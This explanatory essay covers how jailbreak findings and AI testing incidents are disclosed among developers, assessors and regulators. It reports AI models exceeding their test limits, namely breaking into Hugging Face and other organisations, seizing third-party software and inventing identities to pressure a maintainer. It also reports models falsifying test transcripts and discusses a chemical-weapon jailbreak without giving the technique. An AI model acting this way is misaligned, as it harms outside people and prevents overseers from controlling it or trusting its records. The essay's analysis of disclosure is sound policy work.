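Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets one of Anthropic's models to help with a chemical weapon, and suspects that it would also work on models from OpenAI and Google. Whether OpenAI and Google hear about it depends mainly on the agreements the researcher has signed and on what Anthropic decides to do. The main American and European laws don't require anyone to tell the other companies, but they do affect what a company risks by sharing the information.

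### What the researcher signs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only Anthropic and OpenAI give researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report one related to weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a bug bounty program and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the finding against criteria the researcher can't see. Both companies forbid disclosure without their consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

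Researchers who won't sign have few alternatives. Google's product has a thumbs-down button, but researchers can't use it to describe a technique and get no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

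The table shows whom the researcher may tell under each arrangement.

| How the researcher reports | Other developers | Governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty for weapons jailbreaks | Only with the company's consent | Only with the company's consent | Only with the company's consent |
| Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
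| No programme | Yes | Yes | Yes, but attackers would see it too |
| The agreement Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose | Yes, if the flaw affects their models | Yes | In outline, after a repair or an agreed delay |

The first row gives the plain reading of the bounty terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the terms ambiguous about sharing information with other developers, and a court might refuse to enforce a promise not to tell officials about a public danger. Few researchers would want to test either point in court at their own expense.

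The agreement binds the researcher but not Anthropic, which could warn OpenAI and Google the same day through the Frontier Model Forum. The researcher's silence does the other companies little harm if Anthropic warns them, but if it doesn't, nobody else may. A bigger bounty programme on these terms would uncover more flaws but leave one company to decide whether to share them. The published terms for assessors who work inside developers leave a similar gap. Anthropic's open channel allows both scrutiny and sharing, but it pays nothing and covers only one kind of misuse of one model.

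### Why developers ask for silence

The best reason for secrecy is that a jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has repaired the model. Some danger remains after the repair, because the researcher's evidence may include working instructions for a weapon and the technique may still succeed on older models or other companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument, and their proposed agreement would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret and let researchers publish only a general account.

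But this reason doesn't explain why the researcher isn't allowed to tell OpenAI's security team, which would want to keep the technique from attackers as much as Anthropic does. In traditional software security, people who found a flaw could privately warn other affected companies while the vendor prepared a patch, despite the extra risk of a leak.

Anthropic has also argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. That is a good reason to pay researchers, but a developer can pay them without requiring them to keep a finding from other developers.

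Developers also have less public-spirited motives. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a record of successful jailbreaks could help someone suing them. OpenAI showed its concern about liability in April 2026, when it testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. It retreated after public criticism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that current agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. They may be right about the effect, but they have no direct evidence of what the companies intended.

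Strict terms may also reduce scrutiny. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, a user with relevant interests wrote on the forum Hacker News that signing was "a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away.

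### Protection for people who test

The researcher could avoid the bounty's restrictions by warning all three companies before signing anything. But to know whether the jailbreak works on OpenAI's and Google's models, the researcher would have to try it, and developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers. A company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for one in an open letter in March 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cited the letter and compared the idea to protections for people who test computer security. Shayne Longpre and fellow researchers have developed the idea further, arguing first for legal protection,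 then for disclosure rules that cover safety problems as well as security flaws, and then for shared infrastructure to carry the reports (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

A safe harbour would help researchers find out whether a flaw in one developer's model also affects others, and therefore which other developers need a warning. But each company can waive only its own rules, so if only Anthropic adopts a safe harbour, researchers still can't safely test GPT or Gemini models.

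The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, offers some protection to outside evaluators. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against evaluators to whom they have given access, if the evaluators avoid specified harms and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The promise doesn't cover researchers whom no company has accepted as evaluators. The company normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days.

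Brundage and colleagues instead use "safe harbour" to mean protecting the developer. A developer that reported its own flaws would be treated leniently, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency treats factories that report their own violations. This would make developers more willing to admit a flaw, but it wouldn't free the researcher to tell anyone about it.

### How often flaws carry over

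These restrictions matter most if flaws found in one company's model often exist in others. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbreaks of one language model also worked on many others. Zhu and colleagues write that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another. Neither group reports how often attacks transfer between current frontier models.

Older figures suggest that the rate at which attacks on one model also work on another varies widely. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed attacks on openly available models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks worked about half the time on GPT-4 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Developers have since added separate filters around their models, so neither number is a good guide to 2026. Universal jailbreaks were found in two of four frontier models, which also suggests that companies differ in how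 exposed they are.

Warning other developers about a jailbreak can be worthwhile even if jailbreaks don't often work on other developers' models. If a jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on each of five other developers' models, and those chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is exposed. At 2% each, the chance is about 10%. Similar training methods probably make models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which would lower the chance that any of the five are exposed but raise the average number exposed when at least one is.

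The Frontier Model Forum could replace these guesses with data. When a member shares a jailbreak, the others presumably try it on their own models, and the Forum could publish the success rate without describing any technique.

### What the 2015 Act protects

If Anthropic warns OpenAI and Google, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect the message. The Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for security purposes, even where other laws would forbid it. The recipient must follow any lawful limits the sender puts on further sharing.

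Exchanging this information doesn't violate American antitrust law, but the exemption excludes prices, customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning". Anthropic could therefore describe the jailbreak and the filter that blocks it, but would need separate legal advice before telling rivals that it was postponing a launch until the filter worked. A list of accounts suspected of copying a model is also, in a sense, a customer list, which may have contributed to the uncertainty about competition law that limited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared about distillation. The Act doesn't affect European competition law.

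Nobody can sue a company for sending or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act, but someone harmed through use of the jailbreak could still sue Anthropic over the weak safeguard. The Act creates no duty to act on a warning, though a plaintiff might argue under ordinary negligence law that OpenAI knew of the flaw and did nothing.

If Anthropic also shares the indicator with the government, the public can't obtain it through federal or state records laws. Nuclear operators had weaker protection in *Critical Mass*, where the outcome depended on whether their reports counted as confidential. The U.S. Code also bars federal, state and local authorities from using what Anthropic gives them to regulate or penalise its lawful activities, though they may draw on it when writing rules about the security of information systems.

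That ban applies to indicators that a company has given to a government under the Act. It doesn't explicitly cover a message between two developers that a regulator later demands from one of them. A developer must still file any report that another law requires, and officials may be able to use that report against it even if it contains the same facts as the protected indicators.

These protections do little for our researcher. Under the U.S. Code, the Act does not override contracts or terms of service, so the researcher's non-disclosure agreement stays in force, although the Act protects Anthropic when it warns OpenAI. For developers, the Act links scrutiny to sharing, because they can give officials and rivals the same warning without giving the officials grounds for a case against them.

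### Does a jailbreak count?

All these protections depend on whether a jailbreak is a cyber threat indicator. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify, for example, a security vulnerability or a way to defeat a security control. The U.S. Code (2024) defines security controls as controls that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system and its information.

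The Act easily covers an attempt to steal model weights or a trick that makes an AI agent hand over a user's files. A chemical weapons jailbreak is harder to classify, because the safeguard it defeats protects people outside the system, and Anthropic's computers and data may be unharmed. Anthropic's lawyers could argue that a model made to ignore its operator's restrictions has lost its integrity. An opponent could reply that the Act excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms of service, which fairly describes a customer coaxing a forbidden answer out of a chatbot. Anthropic would have a better case for a jailbreak that helps with hacking, since it contributes to attacks on information systems.

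The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) says the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

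Protection for sharing information is therefore clearest for breaches of a developer's own network, which outsiders rarely see, and less certain for flaws in models, which outsiders are well placed to find.

### Lapses and extensions

The Act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it, extending it first to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported a further extension to December 11. Warnings that companies sent while the Act was in force stay protected after it expires, but warnings sent after that are not.

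*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't support a long renewal without a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress for the ten-year renewal, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack.

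The lapses are a rough test of how much the Act matters. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting or expanding their sharing. That possible discouragement seems more relevant to AI developers, because Daniel's members were already used to sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their agreement six months before the first expiry and were still reporting successful exchanges the following February, but the Forum didn't disclose when those exchanges took place.

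The Act's expiry wouldn't make sharing illegal. In 2014, before the Act existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a company lawyer would have to rely on that assurance rather than a statute, and might well advise waiting before sharing information about an unfamiliar kind of flaw in a model.

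### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers to report certain incidents to an authority. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of RAISE in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

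| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers report? | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Similar incidents, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Serious incidents", within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who may see the report? | The state's emergency services office and attorney general, who may pass it to the governor, legislature, federal government and state agencies | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass it to other government bodies | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
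| Can officials use it in enforcement? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these laws requires Anthropic to report our jailbreak while it is only a finding. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. Even a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's definition closely follows California's.

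The EU's rules cover more incidents than California's. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious security breach, including a theft of model weights, whether or not anybody was hurt. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. If an attacker used the jailbreak to make a weapon that killed one person, Anthropic would have to tell the AI Office once it learned of the model's role. The same death might not qualify under California's category for catastrophic harm, which is meant for incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

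The state laws keep reports within government. California exempts the reports from its public records law and directs agencies to consider trade secrets and security when passing them on, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state must publish an annual anonymised summary from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, and New York will begin annual reports in 2028. A summary published months after a jailbreak is reported comes too late to help other developers respond to it. European officials must protect trade secrets in the reports they receive, but may exchange the reports with other authorities for enforcement.

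None of the three systems has the 2015 Act's ban on regulatory use. California's attorney general can receive reports and seek civil penalties. In New York, the office that receives reports also enforces parts of the law, according to Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the office may send reports to the attorney general. The AI Office reads reports for the European Commission, which can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

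A developer still has reason to report, because not reporting is a violation, but it has little reason to explain much. The California statute reproduced by Counsel Stack requires a report to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. It doesn't require the developer to explain which safeguard failed or why.

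The two state laws mostly treat outside scrutiny and sharing among developers separately. Their narrow definitions let developers discuss ordinary jailbreaks with one another without triggering a report, as the Frontier Model Forum wanted. Once somebody has been hurt, however, the two could conflict, because a dated message to rivals would help prove when a developer discovered the incident, and therefore whether its report was late. Neither law requires the authorities to warn anyone, and neither requires outside audits. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York dropped an audit requirement from earlier drafts.

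The EU's rules can both hinder and help the sharing of security information. A developer whose weights have been stolen must report the theft within five days to a body that may penalise it, and its lawyers may want to finalise that report before anyone writes to a rival. But the code also calls for independent evaluators to assess the riskiest models in most cases, and its limits on retaliation and delay help their findings reach other companies.

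### One report for everyone who can act

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more direct solution, "routing mechanisms" that would carry an outsider's findings to the developer and every other party that might need to act. A report of our jailbreak would go to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. Other flaws might concern companies further up or down the supply chain. If a model readily produces sexual images of children, for example, its data suppliers should check their collections for real ones, and companies that build products on it should test those products.

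They suggested using the same routes for incident reports and authorising agencies to share anonymised findings when other developers could benefit. They also wanted companies that could fix a flaw to be notified before its details became public. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which adopted incident reporting but did not include other developers among those to whom officials may send individual reports.

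Researchers have begun to build routes for reporting. Zhu and colleagues released a tool called FLARE-AI in July 2026. The person reporting enters six basic facts, and up to 30 if the case needs them. The tool then suggests which developers, security coordinators and incident databases should receive the report, and the person chooses among them. Reporting separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. *FLARE-AI*, the paper behind the tool, drew on 12 existing reporting systems and 49 experts, and found that organisations receiving reports rarely share them with one another.

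At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which also handles Gold Eagle's reports. Carnegie Mellon University says the centre's experts will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to grade jailbreaks by a common standard, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem before the finder could publish. Developers would jointly fund the rewards for finding jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments, so his organisation could gain work from such a system, but he also has first-hand experience of how developers respond to reports.

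Routing links scrutiny to sharing more directly than the other arrangements do, because a discovery in one company's model becomes a warning to the rest whether or not that company chooses to share it. Like Gold Eagle, it would also create a tempting target for hackers, though a coordinator could limit the damage by sending the full technique only to companies whose models fail a first test.

Routing a report to several developers can't release a researcher from a contract. If our researcher uses a working version of FLARE-AI before joining a bounty, all three developers can learn of the jailbreak at once. If the researcher joins Anthropic's bounty first, they will need Anthropic's consent to tell the other two, unless Anthropic adds the exception for affected developers that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

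## The testing incidents of July and August 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models had attacked real people or organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The dates in most of the disclosures make it possible to trace how news of a security failure travelled between frontier developers.

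| Date | Who learned | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | The public | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face announced it |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Its own models were probably responsible | It followed up an internal alert and compared evidence with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI announced it |
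| July 24 | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organisations | It searched its test records |
| July 27 | Irregular, the company that built the tests, and the organisations Anthropic could reach | The same | Anthropic told them |
| July 28 | AISI | Models it was testing had targeted real people and organisations | Its security team noticed unusual traffic |
| July 29 | OpenAI | One of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test | Irregular told it |
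| July 30 | The public | Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic announced them |
| August 3 | OpenAI | One of its models had taken part in AISI's incident | AISI told it |
| August 4 | The public | AISI's incident and OpenAI's case at Irregular | AISI and OpenAI announced them |
| August 5 | The public | A Meta model had hacked an outside organisation during an Irregular test | The Information, a news site, reported it and Meta confirmed it |

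### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and OpenAI took another week to discover its part in it. OpenAI described how it found out in a technical report on August 26. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's security staff to a hacking test. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

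The two companies had first been in touch three days earlier without realising that OpenAI's models were involved. They made the connection when they compared technical traces, which lawyers for breached companies are often reluctant to release. OpenAI might have stopped its tests sooner if Hugging Face had already known the server's name on July 17 and had mentioned it, but it is unclear when Hugging Face found the name.

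OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that one of its teams had noticed a model exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On June 27 an alert flagged a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 5 OpenAI investigated an outage that its models had caused, and found that the models had taken control of software made by the company JFrog. The leaders handling the outage did not understand why the messages between models mattered. OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

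OpenAI could warn JFrog within a day because software companies have long-standing procedures for reporting flaws. In its published accounts, OpenAI doesn't mention warning other AI developers that models were getting around the limits of their tests. A better channel between companies might not have helped at that stage, because what one OpenAI team saw in May had not reached the people in charge of the July response.

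### How Anthropic came to search its records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began looking for similar incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had some reason to present its review as public-spirited, but the explanation is more believable because crediting a rival with prompting the review was not especially flattering.

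The review began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The review covered 141,006 test runs, of which six had led to a break-in. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so the incidents could easily have gone undetected.

An assessor with no reason to look would probably have missed them too. An auditor who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. The moderate level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose relies on samples of this kind. Anthropic learned what to search for from OpenAI's announcement, which made it worthwhile to search everything. Sharing security information can therefore make scrutiny more effective, even when the developer's own staff carry it out.

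OpenAI's first announcement gave few details. Within three days, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted far more information so that others could learn from the incident. But the incomplete announcement had already prompted Anthropic, a rival, to start checking its own systems the day before.

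A private message with the same content might have worked as well. A public announcement also leads customers, journalists and a company's own staff to ask whether the company has had the same problem, and in this case the effect of those questions cannot be separated from the effect of the information itself.

Anthropic's July review may have missed an incident, since the company's later assessment of how its models had behaved covers four. Such a review also depends on accurate test records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the Hugging Face incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that models had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Anthropic did not report any such tampering, but a developer that searches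 its records for misbehaviour now has to consider whether a model has altered them.

### One assessor, three developers

Anthropic's three incidents, Meta's incident and OpenAI's second incident all happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that checks new models for security risks before frontier developers release them. A mistake in the setup gave models access to the internet in tests that were supposed to be sealed off from it.

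Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted on August 14, traced the public disclosures to a single test scenario and argued that they were not materially separate incidents. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objecting that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. Irregular did not publish the total number of incidents.

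At least three developers were exposed through the same assessor. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) also lists Google among the affected customers, citing reports, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular did not name Google in their accounts. If the developers had used different assessors, a mistake by one would have affected fewer of them.

Irregular held test records from several developers, so it was better placed than any one of them to notice a pattern. It has said it missed the pattern because the break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because a model that is supposed to be hacking looks suspicious even when it is behaving as intended. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that spotting such behaviour was essentially Irregular's job.

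Irregular's reasons may explain why it overlooked the break-ins in its logs, but not why it failed to check that the internet was closed off, which it could have done without reading any logs. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made a similar point in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), calling this a matter of basic controls. The developers could have checked too. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have tested the internet connections beforehand and watched the logs as the tests ran.

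Anthropic told Irregular of the problem on July 27. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular told it of a related incident on July 29, the day before Anthropic went public. Irregular also told OpenAI that models from other developers had been involved in related incidents. No company has explicitly said that Anthropic's message led to Irregular's warning, but it very likely did, since Anthropic wrote that Irregular had not known of the faulty setup until Anthropic detected it. It is unclear when Meta learned of its own incident, or from whom.

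This was an easy case for an assessor because the fault was in Irregular's own test. Irregular could tell OpenAI about OpenAI's models without revealing anything confidential about Anthropic's. The warning is good evidence that an assessor can act quickly, but weaker evidence that confidentiality agreements would let an assessor act quickly when the flaw is a client's.

Irregular also delayed its public account until the affected customers had given theirs, out of respect for their disclosure processes. This was a reasonable courtesy, but companies running similar tests had to wait for the slowest customer or learn of the problem some other way. Irregular called for clearer ways for organisations to coordinate. It wanted rules for sharing evidence such as model transcripts to be in place before an incident, which suggests that adequate rules weren't in place this time.

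### The warning AISI could have used

AISI's incident began on July 25, the day after Anthropic identified its three incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of two simulated hacking challenges, using seven models. In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project, who refused to accept its malicious code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions.

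The cause differed from Irregular's mistake because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. It has since admitted that it did not reconsider that choice quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI had not ruled out such access after OpenAI's announcement four days earlier. It may have thought the announcement had little bearing on its own test, since OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment and AISI's test environment was open by design.

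A more specific warning might have helped. By July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked a real company during a test, and it had already considered the problem serious enough to suspend its own hacking tests. The next day, AISI's runs of the same model, which had internet access and Anthropic's misuse filters turned off, began to go wrong. Neither organisation's published account mentions a warning from Anthropic in between. Anthropic had only a day and was still establishing what had happened, but a short message on July 24 to everyone testing its models could have led AISI to postpone its runs or watch them as they happened.

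There is also no sign that the developers used a private industry channel, such as the one run by the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular did not mention one in their accounts. Anthropic traced the start of its review to OpenAI's public disclosure, and urged other developers in a public post to check their own tests. OpenAI learned of its case at Irregular from Irregular itself. These accounts are only weak evidence that no private channel was used, because companies that had exchanged confidential messages would have had little reason to say so. But if anyone sent a private warning before July 21, it did not prompt Anthropic to begin its search.

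On August 3, six days after discovering the incident, AISI told OpenAI about the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. It had spent part of those six days reviewing all 122 runs. AISI published its report on August 4, after also telling GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and working with it to notify users the model had contacted. OpenAI's own post that day referred to Mythos 5 only as a model from "another lab", although AISI had named the model.

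### Official reactions

On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent 18 questions to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for a time-stamped account of when Meta detected the incident, contacted Irregular and told the affected organisation. She also asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency and whether its models had previously gained unauthorised access to outside systems. She asked for replies and complete transcripts by September 7, and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

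By then, Meta had released much less information than OpenAI or Anthropic. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the incident after The Information's story and promised "a full retrospective" once it had the facts. Blunt Rochester thanked Meta for sharing its preliminary findings but did not mention that journalists had reported the incident first.

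By mid-October, the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that officials had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On December 6, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that, according to people who had spoken to Bloomberg, formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

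Officials wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. The Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, but legal experts dispute whether it covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

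### The independent reviews

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident while its own investigation was still under way. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from what they published, but Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They called the exercise an excellent precedent.

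OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the signs in May and most of those in June, as well as OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers could therefore explain what the models had done, but not why the company had been slow to react. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

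OpenAI's investigation partly followed the pattern that Schwarcz and colleagues found after ordinary breaches. Its outside lawyers hired technical experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist them, an arrangement that can help keep findings out of court. Many companies in that position produce no written report, but OpenAI published one of 37 pages. The report mostly covers technical lessons and leaves much of OpenAI's decision-making for the later review. A plaintiff would probably most want to see the material on decision-making, though there is no evidence that the lawyers chose to leave it out.

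Anthropic and AISI both announced plans to have METR review their incidents as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of tests or faked results.

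### Would the next company disclose?

A company lawyer could cite these reactions as reasons to disclose less. OpenAI published its findings, admitted that it had missed signals and gave outsiders access, but it still faces a possible fine. Anthropic also faces a possible fine, after disclosing break-ins that the organisations it reached had not noticed. Meta said much less, and Stanciuc does not name it among the companies the Commission questioned.

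That comparison does not prove that candour led to the investigations. OpenAI's models had broken into a major platform, and Anthropic's into three organisations, so officials may have started with the most serious known cases. But a company deciding whether to publish may still conclude that disclosure is risky, especially if it thinks nobody would otherwise find out.

Disclosure also has commercial costs. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that customers were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers. A developer that announces a break-in cannot easily predict how much business it will lose, or whether customers would have been angrier if they had learned of it later from someone else.

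The companies' behaviour over the summer suggests the opposite. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, having already seen the demands for more detail. OpenAI disclosed further cases on August 4. Both companies gave resident assessors more access that autumn, so the attention had not made them shut outsiders out. Anthropic's decision to publish is the best evidence of willingness to disclose, although the company was not entirely free to keep quiet. It had told Irregular and was contacting the affected organisations, any of which might have spoken publicly.

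Meta's experience is a reason to doubt that staying silent keeps an incident private. A news report made its incident public, and Meta had to confirm events before it had finished investigating. Exposure was more likely because Meta shared an assessor with two rivals that had already published, so journalists knew which assessor to ask about. As in the environmental studies, a company has more reason to come forward when it expects someone else to reveal the problem.

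Detailed reports also earned more respect than vague ones. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier praised the lessons AISI drew from its incident. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing. Critics interviewed by The Record called Irregular's post evasive, and its reporter contrasted the post with AISI's report, which included the number of incidents and when they were detected. But AISI is a government body with no customers to lose, so its openness is a poor guide to what a company would do.

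Irregular's vagueness does not seem to have hurt the company much. In September it was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and Globes thought the reports of break-ins had not harmed it. Investors may have cared more about the demand for security testing than about the quality of one post. If so, public criticism alone may not be enough to make an assessor explain its failures.

All these disclosures came before the Commission sent its requests for information in October. Developers' willingness to disclose will be better tested when one finds a similar incident knowing that OpenAI and Anthropic may be investigated for theirs. If the Commission treats a company that publishes promptly no better than one that waits for a journalist to report the incident, developers will have much less economic reason to disclose. A penalty for concealment would also give them a reason, but only if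 the law covers internal tests.

### The promised testing standards

On August 4, OpenAI promised to bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other developers in the following weeks to improve shared testing practices. It also promised to help with a white paper from Irregular on how to contain hacking tests. Irregular confirmed the plan on August 14 but gave no publication date, and does not appear to have published the paper by early December.

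Some organisations have changed their practices in the meantime. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on October 1, reports that AISI had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. AISI then resumed most of its testing. It described the changes publicly so that others doing similar work could use them.

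Governments have come closest to producing a common standard. In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. These include technical controls, monitoring, collecting evidence and checking containment before a test resumes. Australia's government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described an earlier White House framework, which covered how to measure a model's hacking ability but not how to contain the model during the test.

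The last three American practices cover reporting, and under them an organisation should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. None of the ten headings mentions other developers or assessors, although "affected parties" could include a company whose models went through the same faulty test. A public report also reaches other developers and assessors, but it may come late. Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying its incidents, and AISI's incident began and ended within those six days.
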